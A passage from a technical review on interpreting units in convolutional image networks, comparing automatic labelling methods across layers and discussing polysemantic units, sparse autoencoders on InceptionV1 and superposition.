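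In a first test, two evaluators scored the labels of 50 random units from each of five layers in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. A score of 1 meant the label fitted most of the unit's ten top images, 0.5 meant it fitted about half of them or was slightly off, and 0 meant it fitted few. The average was about 0.81 for conv1 in both networks, higher than for any later layer. In ResNet-50, it fell to 0.55 in layer2 and rose to 0.70 in layer4. In ResNet-18, the lowest average was 0.41, in layer3.

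In a larger test, crowd workers rated their agreement with each label from 1 to 5, and the results followed a similar pattern. The next table shows these results alongside ratings from Bai and colleagues, who tested another language-based method on ResNet-50.

| Method and network | conv1 | layer1 | layer2 | layer3 | layer4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect, ResNet-18 | 3.83 | 3.58 | 3.56 | 3.33 | 3.71 |
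| CLIP-Dissect, ResNet-50 | 3.90 | 3.48 | 3.41 | 3.38 | 3.50 |
| Describe-and-Dissect, ResNet-50 | not tested | 3.54 | 4.00 | 4.24 | 4.13 |
| Describe-and-Dissect, ResNet-50, interpretable units only | not tested | 3.77 | 3.94 | 4.28 | 3.78 |

With Broden's labels, the first layer of AlexNet had by far the lowest acceptance rate. With CLIP-Dissect's vocabulary, the first layer of both ResNets had the highest ratings. The networks and rating tasks differ, so the scores can't be compared directly, but the two results make it hard to attribute conv1's low acceptance rate to the units themselves. The CLIP-Dissect ratings differ fairly little between layers, and even the lowest-rated layer is well above the 2.61 that random words scored in a check on ten units per layer.

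#### Describe-and-Dissect

Bai and colleagues also removed the word list. In their method, Describe-and-Dissect, one model captions each of a unit's top images, and a language model summarises what the captions have in common as five candidate descriptions. An image generator then produces ten pictures for each candidate. The method ranks the candidates by how strongly their pictures activate the unit and how closely the pictures resemble the unit's original top images.

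Crowd workers rated descriptions of units in four layers of ResNet-50, giving Describe-and-Dissect's descriptions an average of 4.15, compared with 3.67 for CLIP-Dissect, 3.21 for MILAN and 3.14 for Network Dissection. Describe-and-Dissect's ratings rise by 0.7 from layer1 to layer3, while CLIP-Dissect's are almost flat from layer1 to layer4. Replacing the free captions with CLIP's choices from the 20,000 words made the descriptions of units in intermediate layers much less expressive. CLIP-Dissect's restriction to single words may therefore account for some of the apparent weakness of the middle layers in its results.

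Another test by Bai and colleagues suggests that layer1's low rating came mainly from units in which people saw no pattern, rather than from worse descriptions of clear patterns. When volunteers rated only the units they considered interpretable, layer1 and layer4 scored almost the same, at 3.77 and 3.78. The evidence is thin, since each test sampled 50 units per layer and the raters may have differed. The units in which people saw no pattern might be mixed, or they might respond to something precise that is hard to see in ten whole photographs.

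Most of these methods therefore change the conclusions about early layers, but their results show different trends across layers. The choice of language component can matter as much as the choice of layer, as it did for the naming score in the Polysemanticity Index.

### Why more words do not solve the problem

A large vocabulary helps only if the method chooses the right word from it. CLIP-Dissect correctly labelled one early unit "stripes", but it labelled another "zebra" although that unit probably detects only stripes. It also labelled a conv1 unit in ResNet-152 "underwater", although the unit probably responds to blue. Human annotators made the same mistake, so raters may also accept such labels. Some of the highly rated descriptions of conv1 units may therefore fit the photographs but not the unit.

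Bai and colleagues describe a unit in layer1 for which cropped images suggested "blue" and whole images suggested "aquatic". "Blue" is more likely to be right, although the paper presents "aquatic" as the more nuanced description. By the formula for receptive fields, a unit at the end of layer1 in ResNet-50 depends on a window at most 35 pixels wide, which is too little of a photograph to distinguish the sea from a blue wall.

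These mistakes arise because photographs that contain a simple pattern also contain objects, and captions are usually about the objects. A model trained on captions tends to describe a set of striped photographs as zebras, even if the unit would respond just as strongly to a striped shirt. *CLIP-Dissect* reports a worse case, in which the method entirely missed that a conv1 unit responds to white backgrounds because CLIP is not very sensitive to backgrounds.

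The categories used to build a vocabulary can also bias it. *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models* (2023) describes a method that prompts GPT-3, a language model, for visual features of the categories in ImageNet and Places365, then matches those features to units using CLIP. The method produced "squares" for a unit in AlexNet's conv3 and "beak" for one in conv5. A language model will readily list "beak" as a feature of birds, but there are few categories for which it would list an edge at 30 degrees.

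Some early patterns have no ordinary name. The Circuits team borrowed "evolute", a term from geometry, for units that respond to curves facing away from the middle of their window, and had to coin "high-low frequency detector" for another family. Experts can sometimes name patterns that few other people could. In *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018) asked two radiologists and a medical physicist to describe units from networks trained to detect breast cancer. The experts recognised patterns such as calcified vessels and masses with spiky edges, and found that some units mixed masses with calcifications.

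That study covered 134 units, almost all from final convolutional layers. For early layers, the equivalent experts would be people who study edges, curves and textures. The Circuits team's work comes close to this but covers only one network in detail.

Newer labelling methods still find that deeper units detect higher-level concepts. Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP-style text labels on all layers of a ResNet50v2, and found relatively more colours and textures in the lower layers and more animals and objects in the higher ones. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025) also uses CLIP to label every layer, but discards information about where in the image a unit responds. This is a serious loss for early units, whose patterns may fill only a few pixels of a photograph. The trend in what units detect therefore holds up under different vocabularies,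 but the trend in how easily they can be named depends on the vocabulary used.

### What a fairer test would need

A fair comparison between layers would need labels for edges and curves as detailed as Broden's labels for objects. Some of these labels could be generated automatically. A program assigned Broden's colour labels, and a similar one could label each pixel with the angle and sharpness of any edge passing through it. Researchers could also add drawn lines and curves of known position, angle and radius, as the Circuits team did to test its curve detectors.

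Adding classes would not remove the area limit. If the new labels divided edges into twelve angles and each angle covered 10% of the pixels, no edge detector could score above 0.05. One solution is to divide each unit's IoU by the highest value possible given the sizes of its mask and the concept. The hypothetical grey unit would then score 1 instead of 0.02. But a random mask would also score about 0.25 for grey, because a quarter of the pixels are grey, so the researchers would have to compare each score with the score expected by chance.

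The images would also have to be comparable. Units near the output were trained on photographs and may respond unpredictably to a single line on a blank background. If the low-level stimuli are drawings and the objects are photographs, a difference between layers could come from the style of the images. A careful test would use both kinds of image for both kinds of concept, for example by adding drawings of simple objects and photographs with clear edges and curves. It would also record every concept a unit matches, not only the best match, and have people check a random sample of labels from each layer.

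A small experiment in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) partly addresses this problem. It tested one object concept, snakes, and one low-level concept, the boundary between fine and coarse detail that high-low frequency detectors respond to. For each concept, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to detect the concept from a layer's activations. The probe for snakes failed in the earliest layers and became more accurate with depth. The low-level concept was present through most of the network and faded after layer3.

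Both concepts had labels, since a probe was trained to find each one. The result suggests that late layers lose some low-level information as they gain information about objects. However, two concepts are too few to represent a whole layer. A probe also combines the activations of many units, so it can find a concept whether a handful of units detect it cleanly or it is spread across hundreds of units that would not look selective individually.

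## Whether mixing belongs to the layer or to the single neuron

Most of the evidence so far comes from examining units one at a time. If a layer's units look mixed, the network may not have separated the patterns at that depth, or it may represent them by which units respond together. In the second case, the features are distinct in the layer as a whole, though no single unit isolates them. More mixed units towards the output would then show how the network spreads features over its units, but little about how well it separates them.

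### Single units and random mixtures of units

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared single units with random combinations of units. Let $\phi(x)$ be the vector of a layer's activations for image $x$. The usual way to study unit $i$ is to find the images with the largest $\phi(x)\cdot e_i$, where $e_i$ is a vector with a 1 for that unit and 0 for the others. Szegedy and colleagues replaced $e_i$ with a random direction $v$, which gives a random weighted sum of all the units' activations. In a network for handwritten digits and in AlexNet, the top images for random directions seemed to share a theme just as those for single units did. They concluded that high-level units are no more meaningful than random combinations of them.

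Zhou and colleagues tested this claim with Network Dissection. They took the 256 conv5 units of an AlexNet trained on Places205 and multiplied their activations by a random rotation matrix $Q$. Each new channel was a weighted sum of all 256 units, with weights typically around ±1/16. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. It should have stayed about the same if single units were no better than random directions at matching concepts. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The number also fell in ten repetitions on networks trained on Places365 and on ImageNet.

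Rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it. If $f(x)$ is the original layer and $g$ is the rest of the network, the rotated layer is $r = Qf(x)$, and $g(Q^{\top}r)$ gives exactly the original predictions. A Places365 network that started at 50.3% accuracy reached 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with rotated ones after its fully connected layers were retrained. A network can therefore classify scenes equally well whether or not its units match concepts.

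The two studies probably disagree because they used different tests. One rotated channel looked like a consistent head detector in its top images, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit. Looking only at top images is as lenient a test for directions as it is for single units.

The rotation test shows that units are better than random directions, but they may still be worse than carefully chosen directions. The test also covers only AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so it can't show how alignment between features and units changes with depth. Repeating it in conv1 would reveal little, since Network Dissection matched only seven concepts there even without rotation.

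### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

An invented layer with three units shows how clean features can exist without clean units.

| Pattern in the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Teapot | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every unit responds to three of the four patterns. But unit 1 + unit 2 − unit 3 − 1 equals 1 for a cat and zero or less for the other patterns. Similar sums isolate cars and dogs, and the sum of all three units minus 2 isolates teapots. If negative results count as zero, the layer's three mixed units yield four clean features.

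The scheme fails when patterns occur together, which is the interference that superposition has to avoid. A cat and a car at the same position give activations of 2, 1 and 1, so the teapot sum comes to 2 even though there is no teapot.

In a real network, nobody knows the patterns or the sums in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns them from a layer's activations alone. It starts with the list $x$ of all the units' responses at one image position. For each of a large number of possible features, it computes a weighted sum of these responses, adds a constant and replaces a negative total with zero:

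$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

It then tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up one direction $d_i$ for each active feature:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant baseline. For the cat feature in the example, $d_i$ would be (1, 1, 0). Training adjusts all the weights, constants and directions to minimise

$$\Big\|x - b - \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

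The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each position from as few features as possible. A larger $\lambda$ gives sparser but less accurate reconstructions. The formula doesn't refer to human concepts, so people have to examine each feature to find out what it responds to.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used sparse autoencoders to extract many interpretable features from a small language model. A year later, Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1.

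### Mixed units in the first five layers

Gorton trained a separate autoencoder for each of the five layers in which the Circuits team had found its cleanest detectors. Each autoencoder learned from activations at ten positions per ImageNet picture. The sampling favored positions with large responses, because most positions show background and activate few units strongly. The table gives the number of possible features, calculated from the width of each layer or branch.

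| Layer | Units used | Possible features per unit | Possible features |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | all 64 | 2 | 128 |
| conv2d1 | all 64 | 4 | 256 |
| conv2d2 | all 192 | 4 | 768 |
| mixed3a | 128 of 256 (3 by 3 branch) | 8 | 1,024 |
| mixed3b | 96 of 480 (5 by 5 branch) | 8 | 768 |

The preferred orientations of the curve detectors in mixed3b leave gaps around the circle. Gorton tested the learned features on drawn curves, as the Circuits team had tested the units. Some features closely matched known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations that no unit covered. The layer therefore carries information about curves at those orientations that we would miss by inspecting single units.

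The autoencoder also split unit 359, the double curve detector. Of the three features most strongly tied to the unit, two each detected one of its orientations and the third responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error by the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ increased, the maximum activation of the double feature fell and those of the two single-curve features rose. This supports the view that the unit combines two features, although the clean split depends on the researcher's choice of $\lambda$.

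Unit 44 in conv2d1, the network's second layer, is stronger evidence that mixing already occurs in early layers. This unit mixes brightness gradients, colour contrast and Gabor patterns, which the autoencoder separated. One of the resulting features, number 196, detects a brightness gradient fairly cleanly across its range of activation, even though unit 44 is the unit most involved in representing it.

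Gorton shows one interpretable feature from each of the five layers. The units that contribute most to these features range from loosely related to apparently polysemantic. Gorton presents these features as examples and does not report what share of units in each layer is mixed, so we can't tell from them whether mixing is rarer in conv2d1 than in mixed3b or the later layers.

The results for mixed3a and mixed3b also come from one branch of each layer. Gorton had expected features to stay within the branch whose filter size suited them best. In a later autoencoder trained on all of mixed3b, even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5 by 5 branch, and many features seemed to spread across several branches. The single-branch autoencoders must therefore have missed some features.

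### Clean features in later layers

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended the method to mixed4a through mixed4e. These autoencoders keep the 32 strongest features at each position and set the rest to zero, which replaces the penalty on total strength. Each was trained on a whole layer, with 16 possible features for every unit.

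The learned features include animals facing left or right in mixed4b, animals' faces in mixed4c, and particular kinds of dog in mixed4d and mixed4e. Bozoukov traced a circuit in which features for left-facing and right-facing animals combine into one for animals' faces, which contributes to separate features for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs. In mixed4d, the 5 by 5 branch carries roughly 40% to 60% of many animal features, although it has only 64 of the layer's 528 units. So a feature can be concentrated in a small group of units without being confined to a single unit.

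According to Bozoukov, Gorton also found interpretable features in mixed5b and traced a circuit to them from mixed5a. The optimised images for mixed5b had looked like nonsensical collages. If the features are as clean as they seem, the network still separates patterns near its output, and the collages reflect how it distributes those patterns over units. However, Bozoukov's study, like the early-layer one, gives selected examples and no failure rates.

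Fully connected layers near the output show a similar contrast between hidden and output units. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports that hidden units in fc6 and fc7 tend to respond to a variety of concepts. For one fc6 unit, optimisation produced a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub regardless of the starting image. Units in fc8, the output layer, respond to single categories such as "restaurant" or "ostrich". The difference arises because training uses labels to assign each output unit one category, but doesn't assign categories to hidden units.

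#### Splitting a unit by its inputs

Hesse and colleagues separated the patterns in a polysemantic unit without learning a new set of directions. Their method relies on the patterns reaching the unit through different units in the layer below. For example, unit 1660 in ResNet-50 responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers. Some of its input units matter mainly for clocks, some mainly for cauliflowers, and some for both or neither.

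Call the contributions of these three groups $A$, $B$ and $C$. The researchers replace the unit with three copies. The first keeps only the inputs in $A$ and $C$, the second keeps those in $B$ and $C$, and the third keeps only $C$. The network then adds the first two and subtracts the third:

$$(A + C) + (B + C) - C = A + B + C$$

The total equals the original unit's response, so the network's predictions do not change, but the first two copies can now be studied separately.

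Hesse and colleagues applied this to every unit in the last convolutional layer that met their definition of polysemantic. On images of the first class, the first copy averaged 114% of the original unit's activation and the second −9%. On images of the second class, the first averaged −21% and the second 125%. The third copy stayed close to zero.

The result implies that the layer below already distinguishes the two patterns and that unit 1660 combines them again, much as InceptionV1 combines cars and dogs. In these cases, the mixing belongs to the unit. But Hesse and colleagues tested only the last layer and do not report how many of its units were affected, so their results can't show whether such mixing becomes more common with depth.

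### Units and directions at different depths

Colin and colleagues provide the most direct comparison across depth, because they tested people on both units and learned directions from the same layers. For each unit, they took the 300 images that activated it most and factorised the layer's activations into ten directions with no negative weights, rather than using a sparse autoencoder. They then matched the unit with the direction that was most often the strongest on those images. Participants tried to recognise new images that strongly activated either the unit or its matching direction.

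The next table gives the results of the two experiments in which the researchers showed weakly activating images from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, to try to prevent participants from succeeding by elimination.

| | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, single units | 76.2% | 77.1% |
| Average score, directions | 85.1% | 81.5% |
| Correlation with depth, single units | 0.09 | 0.24 |
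| Correlation with depth, directions | 0.35 | 0.38 |

Only the correlations for directions were significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The advantage of directions over single units therefore grew because directions became easier to recognise, and there is no sign that single units became harder to recognise. This fits the idea that later layers contain more recognisable features but mixing keeps single units from showing the full improvement.

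The evidence for that idea is still modest. Each correlation uses about 80 units. A rough test of the difference between the two correlations, which treats units and directions as independent samples, gives p-values of 0.09 for ResNet-50 and 0.34 for VGG-16. The researchers also found that their control for elimination only partly worked. Later directions probably match object categories more closely, so any remaining help from categories would benefit them most.

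Colin and colleagues also measured how closely each direction $d$ aligns with a single unit. In a layer with $p$ units, the score is

$$H(d) = \frac{\sqrt{p} - \|d\|_1 / \|d\|_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1}$$

where $\|d\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights and $\|d\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The score is 1 if the direction uses only one unit and 0 if it uses all of them equally. The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG-16. In a layer of 512 units, a direction spread evenly over about 166 of them would score 0.45. Real directions are less even, so a few units may carry much of the weight, but these scores are far from the one-to-one match that labelling single units assumes.

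This measure could answer the question about depth fairly directly, but the published averages cover whole networks, with no separate figures for each layer.

### When learned directions are mixed or redundant

A sparse autoencoder can also divide one feature into several. In mixed3b, Gorton's autoencoder split unit 376 into a general boundary detector and a detector for boundaries with fur on one side, both at the same orientation. Since a fur boundary is a kind of boundary, the unit could equally be a single boundary detector with a preference for fur. The number of features a unit splits into is therefore a poor measure of how mixed it is.

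The new curve features raise a similar problem, because their number may depend more on the size of the autoencoder than on the network. Orientation varies continuously, so an autoencoder with enough features could place one every 30 degrees or every 5. The features at orientations between those of the units still show that the layer represents them.

Klindt and colleagues clustered the activations in an early layer of a ResNet-50, trained on small pictures in ten categories, and used each cluster as a direction. The images that most activated each direction were more similar to one another than those for single units, which is further evidence that single units are not the best description even early in a network. But they also found a gap between units and clusters in untrained networks. Better directions can therefore exist before training, so finding them does not prove that training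 packed several features into each unit.

Studies of other kinds of networks suggest that the directions themselves need checking. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained sparse autoencoders on three vision transformers. They compared standard measures of autoencoder quality with a score for how well a written explanation of a feature predicts where that feature activates, and checked the score in a user study. The standard measures did not correlate with the score or with one another. An autoencoder that reconstructs a layer accurately from few features may therefore still have features that people can't understand.

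*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that in language models, the features accounting for the largest share of activation were less interpretable than others and more likely to duplicate one another. A collection of good examples could easily leave these features out. Nobody has shown that the same happens in convolutional networks, but the InceptionV1 studies do not rule it out.

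What a direction represents may also depend on how strongly it is activated. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* points out that scaling a layer's activations can switch units in later layers on or off. A weak and a strong response along the same direction could therefore affect the rest of the network differently.

### Why later units might be more mixed

Hesse and colleagues distinguish two possible causes of polysemantic units. A network may have enough units for all its features but represent them along directions that do not line up with the units, or it may have more features than units, which is called superposition. The rotation test shows that the first is possible without any loss of accuracy, and it gives no particular reason to expect more mixing in later layers.

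Training methods could affect this kind of misalignment. Zhou and colleagues found that adding batch normalisation to AlexNet sharply reduced the number of concepts its units matched, although accuracy rose slightly. They suspect that batch normalisation lets the network rotate its features more freely during training. ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation throughout, while the standard VGG-16 does not. This difference may partly explain the lower alignment in ResNet-50, though Colin and colleagues attribute it to greater superposition.

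Superposition gives more reason to expect a trend, because later layers probably have more features to store, each of them rarer. The AlexNet widening experiment partly supports the first point, since adding units to conv5 produced detectors for more concepts, up to a certain width. But the experiment counted matched concepts, so it can't show whether the units in the wider layers were less mixed.

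Later layers are wider, which works against this. So does the growth of receptive fields, because a position in a late layer covers more of the picture and is more likely to contain two patterns at once. A shortage of units could even favour mixing near the input. InceptionV1's conv2d1 has only 64 units, which might explain the mixing in unit 44.

To weigh these effects, researchers would need to know how many features each layer holds, which the existing autoencoders do not measure. Gorton allowed between two and eight possible features per unit, depending on the layer, while Bozoukov allowed 16 per unit and fixed the number active at each position at 32. Some of these features may never activate. Bozoukov cites a language-model autoencoder with 34 million features, of which only 12 million were in use. Researchers could make a more useful comparison by training autoencoders of several sizes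 on every layer of one network, matching them for reconstruction error, and measuring how much of each feature its best single unit carries.
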